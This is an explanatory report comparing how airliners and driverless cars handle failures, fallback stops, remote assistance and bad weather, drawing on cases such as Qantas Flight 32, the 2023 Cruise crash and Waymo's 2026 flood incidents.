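- The warning must sound different from every other warning in the cockpit. The FAA wants it to continue until a pilot silences it or switches the autopilot back on.
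- A pilot who pushes against the controls while the autopilot is on must not create a hazard by doing so.

A malfunctioning autopilot also must not steer the aircraft into danger, but the rule assumes that a pilot will start correcting the problem within a reasonable time.

An autopilot can hide a problem until it disconnects. In February 1985, one of the outer engines on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept countering the uneven thrust while the crew worked on the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured. The FAA now wants autopilots to follow a principle it calls "bark before bite", which means alerting the crew before a disconnection could cause a significant upset.

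### Landing when the pilots cannot see

If the autopilot disconnected just above a runway in fog, pilots who could not see the ground would have only a few seconds to notice, work out where the aircraft was heading and correct its path.

Automatic landing systems handle equipment failures in one of two ways. A fail-passive system stops acting after a failure without pushing the aircraft off its path, and leaves the landing to the pilots. A fail-operational system can lose part of its equipment and still complete the landing.

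Approaches with a fail-passive system have a decision height, often 50 feet above the runway. If the pilots can't see enough of the runway or its lights at that height, they must climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. If they continue and the system fails, they can see well enough to take over.

The European requirements for this equipment, in EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), therefore allow a fail-passive system to fail below decision height, leaving it unable to land the aircraft, in up to one in 1,000 approaches. The manufacturer has to show that the pilots can safely go around by hand from any point down to touchdown, and that the manoeuvre stays safe if the wheels briefly touch the runway.

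An airline with a fail-operational system may be allowed to land with no decision height, so the pilots may see nothing useful before touchdown. The crew use an alert height instead, commonly 100 or 200 feet. If part of the system fails above it, they go around or change to an approach with a decision height. If the failure happens below it, they let the remaining equipment land the aircraft.

EASA requires the total loss of a fail-operational system below the alert height to be "extremely remote", which in certification means a probability of about 1 in 10 million. The pilots may be unable to finish the landing themselves after such a loss, so this limit is roughly 10,000 times stricter than the one for a fail-passive system.

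Fail-operational systems typically need more equipment than fail-passive ones. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* gives two typical fail-passive designs: one autopilot with automatic monitors, or two autopilots with automatic comparison. If the two autopilots disagree, neither can safely continue alone. A fail-operational system typically needs two autopilots that each monitor themselves, or three that the system compares.

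After a first failure, a fail-operational system becomes fail-passive, so a second failure could end the automatic landing. Before they reach the alert height, pilots need to know whether the system can survive another failure. *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, an extract from an aircraft operating manual, labels a system that can survive a failure "CAT 3 DUAL" and one that can't "CAT 3 SINGLE".

EASA also wants the autopilot to stay connected if any single engine fails during the approach, even though the aircraft also loses that engine's generator and hydraulic pump. If the landing system also controls the rudder, it must be able to land or go around after an engine failure without the pilots' help. A complete failure of the ground equipment must not prevent an automatic go-around.

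EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. A manufacturer can't reduce the calculated risk on the grounds that pilots make most landings by hand. The rules also limit the probability of inaccurate landings. For example, the average probability of touching down within 60 metres of the start of the runway should be no more than about one in a million.

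### Planning for a diversion

The longer an aircraft flies after a failure, the more likely it is to have another before landing. The FAA therefore wants the crew to know about some failures that have no effect yet, so they can decide to land early.

Before a flight over an ocean, the airline has to plan for landing at another airport if equipment fails. US rules normally require twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, calculated at their one-engine speed in still air. An airline can get approval to fly farther away, often up to 180 minutes, under the rules for extended operations (ETOPS).

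Before each such flight, the airline chooses diversion airports and checks that the weather there is forecast to be good enough whenever the aircraft might arrive. The aircraft must carry enough fuel to reach one of them if the cabin loses pressure at the worst point on the route, whether or not an engine also fails. It would then have to descend to an altitude where people can breathe, and jet engines use more fuel at low altitude. The system that suppresses fires in the cargo hold must keep working for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, although the FAA puts the probability of such a fire at four in 100 million flights.

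Aircraft manufacturers have to plan for long diversions too. They normally base a safety assessment on a flight of average length, but for these operations the FAA wants them to use the longest flight with the longest diversion.

The FAA looks for no more than two engine shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours across the world fleet before it approves an aircraft type for 180-minute diversions. At that rate, the chance that the second engine also stops during a three-hour diversion is:

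3 hours × 2 in 100,000 per hour = 6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 17,000.

This again assumes that the two failures are unrelated. ETOPS rules let an airline work on the same system of both engines during one maintenance visit only if it takes extra precautions, such as using different mechanics for each engine. This guards against the kind of mistake that stopped the TriStar's engines.

### Qantas Flight 32

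On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 carrying 469 people burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. A badly made oil pipe inside the engine had cracked and caused a fire, and a turbine disc then broke loose and flew apart. Fragments tore through the left wing, cutting wiring, opening fuel leaks and disabling one of the two main hydraulic systems.

The FAA's separate rule on engine bursts requires designers to minimise the danger from the fragments, for example by spacing vital systems apart so that one fragment cannot cut them all. On the A380, the other hydraulic system and electrically powered actuators kept the aircraft under control.

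The autopilot was still usable, and the crew flew a holding pattern near Singapore while they spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings and checklists. The autopilot disconnected more than once during the approach, and at about 1,000 feet the captain left it off and flew the rest by hand. The aircraft was over its normal maximum landing weight and its brakes were not fully working, but it stopped about 150 metres before the end of the runway. The crew could not shut down the engine next to the burst one, and firefighters needed about three hours to stop it. Nobody on board was hurt.

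The flight is strong evidence for spreading out spare systems, since the A380 survived damage to several of them at once. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary crew of two would have managed as well, because there were five pilots in the cockpit, including two there for a routine check of the captain. Investigators also found badly made oil pipes in other engines of the same type. This was a possible common cause of failure, so an A380's four engines were less independent than they appeared.

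## What happens when a driverless car cannot continue?

After its engine burst, the Qantas A380 had to keep flying until the crew could land it. A driverless car with a serious fault can usually stop within seconds. But it has to stop without a driver, often in moving traffic, and then somebody has to restart it or take it away.

### From a fault to a standstill

Suppose a radar fails on a driverless car travelling at 70 mph on a motorway. The car's automated driving system (ADS) detects the fault because the radar stops sending data or its readings no longer match the camera images. The ADS then works out what the car can still do. If the remaining sensors are good enough, it may drive slowly to the next exit. Otherwise it stops somewhere closer, applies the parking brake and turns on the hazard lights. It also contacts the company's remote staff, who can speak to any passengers, send the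 car guidance or send someone to collect it.

The steps are much the same when nothing has broken but the car is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). The ADS can plan for some of these exits, such as reaching the edge of its mapped area. Sudden fog leaves much less time and makes it harder to find a good place to stop.

### Choosing where to stop

The choice depends on which parts of the car still work. The times in this table are illustrative and assume the car starts at 70 mph.

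| Stopping place | What the car has to do | What must still work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In its lane** | Brake and stay between the lines | Brakes, steering, power, computing and some forward sensing | About 8 seconds |
| **On the shoulder** | Find a gap, change lanes, check that the shoulder is clear and brake | All of the above, plus sensing to the side and rear | About 25 seconds |
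| **At a car park two miles away** | Keep driving in traffic at reduced speed | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | About 3 minutes |

The shoulder figure allows 20 seconds to get there and a few more to brake from 50 mph. The last row assumes an average speed of 40 mph.

A car needs more working equipment to reach a better stopping place, so one with a severe fault may have to stop somewhere dangerous. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition allows for this by letting the condition vary with the type and extent of the failure. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, objected on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that such a definition sets no minimum standard. Under such a definition, if an automated driving system could only ever stop in its own lane, doing so would count as reaching its minimal risk condition, and the system would always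 qualify as Level 4.

Smith would instead ask what a working ADS could have done with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no ADS could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is acceptable. But suppose a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but Smith would count this as a failure of the ADS, because the car could still have reached the shoulder with a working ADS.

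He admits it is hard to say where the ADS ends and the rest of the car begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Even so, his test is more useful to a regulator than SAE International's definition, because a company could not lower the standard by leaving out a backup sensor.

### Eight seconds of braking

Even the simplest stop needs several systems to keep working after a fault. Consider a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), a firm rate that also appears as a threshold in an annex to the draft global technical regulation, according to working papers from UNECE (2026). At 70 mph the car covers 31.3 metres per second:

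31.3 ÷ 4 = 7.8 seconds to stop.

31.3 × 7.8 ÷ 2 = 122 metres.

If the brakes lost power after four seconds, the car would still be doing about 34 mph. If the steering jammed with the car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, the car would drift about two metres sideways before it stopped, and a typical freeway lane leaves less than one metre on each side.

The brakes, steering, power supply, computing and sensing must therefore all be fail-operational, at least until the car stops. Stolte and colleagues found that writers on car systems disagree about this qualification. Some call a system fail-operational if it keeps enough function to reach a defined end state, while others expect it to continue operating normally. A carmaker that advertises fail-operational brakes may mean only that they will work until the car stops.

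This is still a much easier requirement than an airliner's. Take the channel from the aircraft example, which fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and suppose a vehicle has already lost one of its two channels. The chance of losing the other before the vehicle stops or lands is:

- **Stopping in lane (8 seconds):** about 1 in 45 million.
- **Driving to a car park (3 minutes):** about 1 in 2 million.
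- **A three-hour diversion in an aircraft:** about 1 in 33,000.

As before, the figures assume that the failures are unrelated and that the second channel was working at the start. They show why a car can manage with fewer backups than an airliner, as long as it stops soon.

Braking harder would shorten the exposure further. If the car braked as hard as the model driver in the UN's lane-keeping regulation can, it would stop in about four seconds, but the driver behind would have less time to react. Leon Brettin, an engineer at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and colleagues had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. They tried different braking rates and reaction times, and concluded that stopping this way can be unsafe. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal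 Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that a car has to take account of its surroundings for its stop to count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### A stopped car can still be in danger

A driverless car can still be hit after it has stopped. A driver approaching at 70 mph who reacts and brakes like the UN's model driver needs about 100 metres to stop, compared with about 27 metres at 30 mph. A car that stops just beyond a bend is therefore in far more danger on a motorway than on a city street.

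A minimal risk condition only has to lower the risk of a crash. Stolte and colleagues reserve "safe state" for a state without unreasonable risk, so a stopped car may not be in one. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) calls for hierarchies of these conditions to suit different failures. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) summarise the argument that anyone judging whether a stop is acceptable should consider how often the car stops, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the problem. A car that stops in its lane once a month and waits half an hour for a tow truck spends more time exposed than one that stops there twice a week for a minute.

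### What the UN rules require of a stop

UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026) sets out when an automated driving system (ADS) must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. According to the guidance proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation does not specify how the car should get there or what state it must end up in. The proposal mentions hazard lights only as a possibility. Another proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), adds that after leaving the conditions it is designed for, an ADS must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is on call to take over.

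Reporting has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report cases in which an ADS needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on this requirement, noted two things that the text did not make them report:

- The car stops, but in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define.
- The car stops, but comes into conflict with other traffic while doing so.

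A car that stopped across the exit of a fire station might therefore count as a success, unless it also caused a collision or another event that the manufacturer must report. This makes it harder for authorities to learn which stops are dangerous, even though the rules depend heavily on monitoring cars in service.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco, then tried to pull over with her underneath it. She had been crossing against the signal, and a human driver in the next lane hit her first and fled. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events from the robotaxi's data, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The times are relative to the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian:

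- **2.9 seconds before:** a Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking.
- **0.8 seconds before:** she lands in the robotaxi's lane.
- **Impact:** the robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her.
- **1.8 seconds after:** the robotaxi stops, but moves off again in less than a tenth of a second.
- **8.8 seconds after:** it stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

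Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many types of collisions and to stay where they were after others. To tell where the impact had occurred, the software used its record of nearby objects from just before the collision. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's body hid most of her from its laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg. The software classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car and directed the car to pull over.

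The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was meant to end up, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The software never recognised the woman beneath the car, although a left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

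Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a backup computer running the same program would probably have made the same choice. The firm also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent's summary says that a collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis to argue that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She landed about 6.6 metres ahead, and a car travelling at 18.4 mph needs about 4.5 metres to stop if it brakes as hard as the UN model driver can. That leaves roughly a quarter of a second to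 react, which is too short for a person but may be long enough for a computer.

Koopman's criticism of the second movement is harder to dispute. The car had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost track of her and hit something, and he thinks it should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. If cars stayed put after every impact, some would block traffic after trivial bumps, but that would usually delay other drivers by only a few minutes, whereas moving unnecessarily could kill someone trapped under the car.

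Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this problem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 100 million miles a year could therefore have between one and ten such collisions a year. Cruise said that with the software update, the car would have stayed where it was.

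Cruise also lost its regulator's trust over the second movement. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that the officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that employees had played or tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. They also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings.

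### What remote staff can do

In remote assistance, staff advise the car while its automated driving system (ADS) still drives. They might look through its cameras and draw a path on a screen to guide it around an obstacle. In remote driving, a person controls the car directly, often with a steering wheel and pedals.

Remote assistants usually can't prevent a crash that is seconds away. No one was continuously supervising the Cruise car remotely. According to Koopman, its assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Even an open connection has some delay. If sending video and commands took half a second in total, a car at 30 mph would travel nearly seven metres before it responded to anything the operator saw.

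The ADS can also reject advice, which protects passengers from a careless instruction but may leave a car stuck. In his post about Waymo's traffic jams, discussed below, Smith raises the possibility that the ADS might reject every suggestion from remote staff.

A lost connection is most dangerous when the car has been relying on remote help to go somewhere its ADS cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls an operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the ADS is left without help in conditions it was not designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

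One proposal would allow remote operation only where the car could still make a suitable stop by itself, perhaps using a separate system built for that purpose. This condition is sensible because nobody can guarantee a mobile connection, but it would rule out remote help in some of the places where companies most want it.

The original versions of the UN rules did not address remote assistance, according to UNECE. Under proposed guidance, however, manufacturers could rely on remote intervention to obey police instructions, such as an order to move out of the way, or they could let the officer drive the car.

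### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, based on videos on social media, that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. In one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in groups.

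Suppose 20 remote staff can each answer one request for help a minute. If the fleet normally makes ten requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block others, which may then need help too.

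Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images of the event showed some robotaxis blocking others. A company might then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if its software handles each request separately. Smith, who wrote partly before Waymo gave its explanation, also suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

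He says that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. On that view, some of the Waymo cars were not behaving like Level 4 vehicles during the power cut, even though they stopped without hitting anything.

The figure of 7,000 signals shows that the cars could often cope, but Waymo did not say how many got stuck or how long they waited. Its main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should then make fewer requests for confirmation, which should shorten the queues. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and the change removes some of these human checks when traffic is unusually confused.

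Events other than power cuts can also strand many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. These events show that a company cannot plan its remote staff and tow trucks as if cars broke down independently. They do not show that the fix for power cuts failed, because they had different causes.

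### Getting the car moving again

Most rules and research on fallback end when the car stops. Kröger and Brettin looked at what happens next, in a paper from August 2026 that covers privately used cars. They list nearly 30 reasons for a stop, in three groups:

- **Failures and disturbances within the ODD**, including a crash, a computer fault, a lost radio link, flash ice or a passenger grabbing the controls.
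- **Reaching the limits of the ODD**, for instance because the sensors no longer provide reliable information.
- **Events the designers did not allow for**, such as a combination of circumstances that they thought too unlikely to consider.

A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain ends, but one with a broken power supply may not. A remote operator therefore has to find out why the car stopped, often using data from the car that has just failed, and then decide whether it should stay, "limp" to a better place or rejoin traffic.

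Kröger and Brettin see a strong case for quickly moving a car out of a motorway traffic lane. But a damaged car might swerve into the next lane, or lose its connection and stop somewhere worse. Other drivers may already be steering around it and could be surprised when it moves. A car on the hard shoulder is usually safer, and even if its fault has cleared, pulling out into fast traffic may be riskier than staying there. In a town, slower traffic gives the operator more time to arrange a recovery.

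To test these ideas, groups of up to eight knowledgeable people drew "scenario trees" for five of the reasons. These diagrams follow an event through a series of yes-or-no questions. In most cases, the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. Many sequences ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with part of its ADS still defective. The exercise was useful for finding problems, but it can't show how often these outcomes would happen because the branches had no probabilities.

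Existing rules give the operator only limited help. Under the EU regulation, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. In Germany, the remote supervisor reviews manoeuvres that the ADS proposes and may have to suggest another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, if the ADS can't move the car away itself, only a driver who is present at the car may do so. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure for a car whose fault remains, or for one that could drive but has lost a backup, such as its second power supply.

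The EU condition might not have stopped the Cruise car from moving either. Its software did not classify the first stop as a minimal risk condition, because the car was still carrying out the fallback to reach one. A rule to prevent that kind of accident would have to cover any movement after a collision, including movement during the fallback.

Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the ODD to places where the car could make an acceptable stop, even if it can drive elsewhere. Airlines already plan ocean routes similarly, so that a damaged aircraft could reach an airport. Applied strictly, this limit would keep driverless cars off long bridges and out of tunnels that have no shoulder, unless they could reliably reach the far end with some equipment broken.

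## How does each cope with bad weather?

Companies can keep driverless cars out of bad weather, just as Kröger and Brettin would keep them off bridges where the cars could not stop. Airlines avoid bad weather too, but a flight may meet a storm or an icy cloud hours after take-off. Certification rules therefore specify weather that an airliner must withstand.

### Weather as a design condition

The icing rules define a range of cloud conditions by temperature, water content and droplet size. An airliner approved for icing must fly safely in any cloud within this range, where typical droplets measure up to about 0.05 millimetres across. The droplets are supercooled, meaning they are still liquid below freezing, and they turn to ice when they hit the wing. A separate set of conditions covers the larger droplets in freezing drizzle and freezing rain.

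The rules require an airliner's structure to withstand gusts of up to 56 feet per second at sea level, and weaker gusts at higher altitudes. The structure must carry the resulting load without permanent damage, and one and a half times that load for three seconds without breaking. Lightning strikes an airliner about once a year on average, and any electronics needed for continued safe flight and landing must keep working through a strike.

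Automatic landing has its own wind limits, which can be stricter than the aircraft's. An Airbus A320 can typically land itself in a crosswind of up to 20 knots, while test pilots have landed it by hand in 33 knots with stronger gusts. When the crosswind is too strong for automatic landing, the crew land by hand. If there is also dense fog, they have to land elsewhere.

Manufacturers also need a probability for the weather when they calculate how often a failure could cause an accident. As with fog, the FAA normally wants them to use a probability of 1 for any specific condition the aircraft is designed for. Its guidance lists values for other conditions that they can use without further justification:

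| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary icing** | 1 |
| **Large supercooled droplets** | 1 in 100 per flight hour |
| **Gusts and turbulence at the design limit** | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| **Crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing** | 1 in 100 per flight, or 3 in 1,000 in a newer study |
| **Headwind above 25 knots at take-off or landing** | 1 in 100 per flight, or 5 in 1,000 in a newer study |
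| **Icing worse than the aircraft is certified for** | No accepted figure |

Where there is no accepted figure, the manufacturer must justify any value below 1.

### One failure in the wrong cloud

Suppose a part fails once in 10 million hours, and its failure is catastrophic only in large supercooled droplets:

1 in 10 million × 1 in 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

The result meets aviation's limit, but the FAA would still normally reject the design. Under its guidance, a catastrophe caused by a single failure plus weather is "in general not acceptable". Manufacturers can ignore such a combination if the weather has a probability of about 1 in 10 million or less, or lies outside the normal flight envelope. Large droplets are about 100,000 times too common to meet that probability threshold.

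Two much less reliable parts could pass if either can do the job alone. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing both during a one-hour flight is 1 in 100 million. Multiplying that by the 1 in 100 chance for the droplets gives 1 in 10 billion.

Both calculations assume that the weather does not cause the failures. The FAA tells manufacturers to check this, because a part that large droplets can damage will tend to fail when the aircraft needs it. If the first part's failure were catastrophic in ordinary icing, the icing would count as certain and the result would be 100 times the limit.

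### Roselawn

On 31 October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 turboprop crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. Controllers had kept it in a holding pattern for more than half an hour because of delays at Chicago, and it was flying through freezing drizzle and rain.

The aircraft had inflatable rubber strips along the front edges of its wings to break off ice. The large droplets ran back before freezing and built a ridge of ice behind the strips, where inflating them had no effect. The autopilot was flying when the crew retracted the flaps during a descent, which made the wings meet the air at a steeper angle. The disturbed airflow behind the ridge then pulled the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, sharply to one side. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled until its wings were nearly vertical. It hit the ground less than half a minute later.

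The ATR 72 was approved to fly in icing conditions, but the certification rules of the time did not cover droplets this large. US investigators blamed the manufacturer for not telling airlines enough about earlier incidents, and criticised French and American regulators. The French authorities disagreed and put more weight on the crew's actions.

In 1996 the FAA told pilots of many aircraft to leave severe icing and not to use the autopilot while they saw signs of it, because the autopilot could hide changes in how the controls felt. Turning off the autopilot only works as a precaution when a pilot is there to take over.

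The new icing standard took far longer. The FAA published its rule on large droplets in November 2014, 20 years after the crash. The rule covers new designs that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have unpowered controls. A manufacturer may show that the crew can detect large-droplet icing and get out of it safely, instead of showing that the aircraft can stay in it.

### Decisions before take-off

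Much of an airline's protection from weather comes from planning. In the United States, a dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility for each airline flight with the captain, and both must be satisfied that it can go safely. They normally have to name an alternate airport unless the destination is forecast to have cloud no lower than 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after. When an alternate is needed, the aircraft carries enough fuel to reach the destination, fly on to the alternate and continue for another 45 minutes.

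Airlines also plan for slippery runways. If the forecast suggests the runway will be wet, US rules normally require it to be at least 15% longer than the minimum for a dry one. If a storm closes the destination, controllers can hold flights bound for it on the ground at other airports, so that fewer aircraft arrive with nowhere to land. Crews already in the air can steer around the storm, wait, or divert to their alternate airport.

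### What weather does to a car's sensors

An automated driving system (ADS) depends on sensing the road, so rain or fog can impair it even when every part is working. Water on a camera lens blurs the image, and snow hides lane markings. Fog weakens lidar's laser pulses on the way out and back.

Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of a light beam's strength remains. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away therefore returns about 5% of the laser light it would return in clear air. For an object 100 metres away:

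5% × 5% = 0.25%.

Falling snow and spray from lorries also reflect some of the light, and the software may mistake them for solid objects. Radar waves are about four millimetres long, much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog with little loss. But radar gives a coarser picture and cannot read a painted line or a temporary sign. Wet snow on the radar's cover can also weaken the signal.

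A car with all three kinds of sensor can often cope when weather affects one of them. A blizzard can affect all three at once, which makes it a shared cause of failure, like the fluid leaking onto two aircraft systems. Heaters, wipers and air jets help keep the sensors clean but can't clear the air in front of them.

In 2021, the American Automobile Association tested ordinary driver assistance in simulated rain by spraying water onto the cars' windscreens. At 35 mph, cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stationary target vehicle in 33% of runs. Cars with lane-keeping systems left their lane in 69% of runs. These cars had far fewer sensors than a robotaxi, so the percentages are a poor guide to how Waymo's cars perform in rain. The spray mainly obscured the camera's view and left the road dry, so the tests probably understate the total effect of heavy rain.

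### Less grip and a moving limit

Rain and snow also lengthen every stop. If the tyres can brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity on a dry road, 0.5 on a wet one, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13, 18, 46 and 92 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. The ADS has to slow down before it needs to brake, but it may not detect that a bend is icy until the wheels begin to slip. Its fallback of stopping in its lane also works less well on ice, because both the car and the driver behind take longer to stop.

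Driverless car companies set weather limits in the operational design domain (ODD). They might exclude snow, for example, or rain above a certain rate. They can check the forecast before sending cars out, but each car also has to detect when conditions reach the limit during a trip. It can compare readings from its different sensors, measure how much laser light the air reflects, and check for wheel slip.

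Floods are harder to cover with such limits. A street may flood because of a blocked drain or a high tide, and it may stay flooded after the rain stops. Calm water can reflect laser pulses away from the car like a mirror, and its surface does not show how deep it is. About 30 centimetres of fast-moving water can sweep away a small car.

### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed, but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The report does not give the location or the outcome. Claims Journal (2026) reported that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio and that Waymo's service there had been suspended since late April, so this was probably the same car.

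The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The ADS had detected the danger but responded to it incorrectly. Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day, narrowing the conditions in which the cars could operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

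The interim remedy soon proved inadequate. More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, as AJC (2026), the website of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reported. Waymo said that one car needed recovery and that the storm delayed "a handful" of others. One of the passengers was Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for AJC, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. By her account, her car got stuck three times:

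- It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for five to ten minutes, then got out by itself.
- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with deeper water while other cars were getting through in the shallower one. An agent reversed it out again.

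Her second stop suggests a different problem from the one in April, because a car that enters water at normal speed has probably not recognised the water. In the car park, the manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk took the car into the flood. It is unclear whether the agents drove the car directly or only advised the ADS.

Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued an alert. The Next Web reported that Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on these alerts, although Waymo described them as only one input. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which weather data would not predict.

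Waymo had suspended service in six US cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA was in contact with the company about Atlanta and said it was prepared to act. Waymo planned to add more software safeguards and limit access to areas prone to flash floods, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week.

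### The Bay Area storms of November 2026

Waymo had more warning in San Francisco on 18 November. Some cars still got stuck, although the company had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them entirely, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20 am, in front of water spouting from manholes, and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. The Machine Record, an incident register that summarises press reports, lists another car disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. A third car, carrying a passenger from North Beach to Mission Bay, had been travelling for an hour and a half and had pulled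 over at least ten times. The passenger wrote that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling at once.

Waymo paused service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 am. Barmann reports that it stayed suspended for the rest of the day.

On Oak Street, the car stopped before the water, as the April car should have done. Stopping probably protected the car, but it made the traffic worse, because a human driver could have used the shallow lane or turned around. Some human drivers also failed to cope, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater elsewhere in the city at about 10:35 am.

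Four days later, Waymo announced another pause before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that service stopped at 4 am on Monday 23 November, and that the company cited forecasts of severe rain, very high tides and public safety advisories. City officials were asking everyone to avoid nonessential travel. Barmann (2026) noted in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the pause had no end date. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that Waymo had paused its San Francisco service for a flash flood warning once before.

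### Is stopping the service a success?

The same storms disrupted airlines. On 18 November, the FAA temporarily stopped flights at San Francisco's airport. 星島日報's *三藩市暴雨逼近百年紀錄 SFO一度全面停飛* (2026) reported delays of about three hours and downtown rainfall close to a daily record from 1918. The airport later expected flooding to ground planes over Thanksgiving, but had dropped that forecast by 24 November, according to KTVU's *SFO no longer expecting flooding to ground planes for Thanksgiving travel* (2026). Focal News' *Wind and Rain Snarl SFO Travel on Busiest Post-Thanksgiving Sunday* (2026) reported that wind and rain on 29 November delayed more than 500 flights and led to dozens of cancellations.

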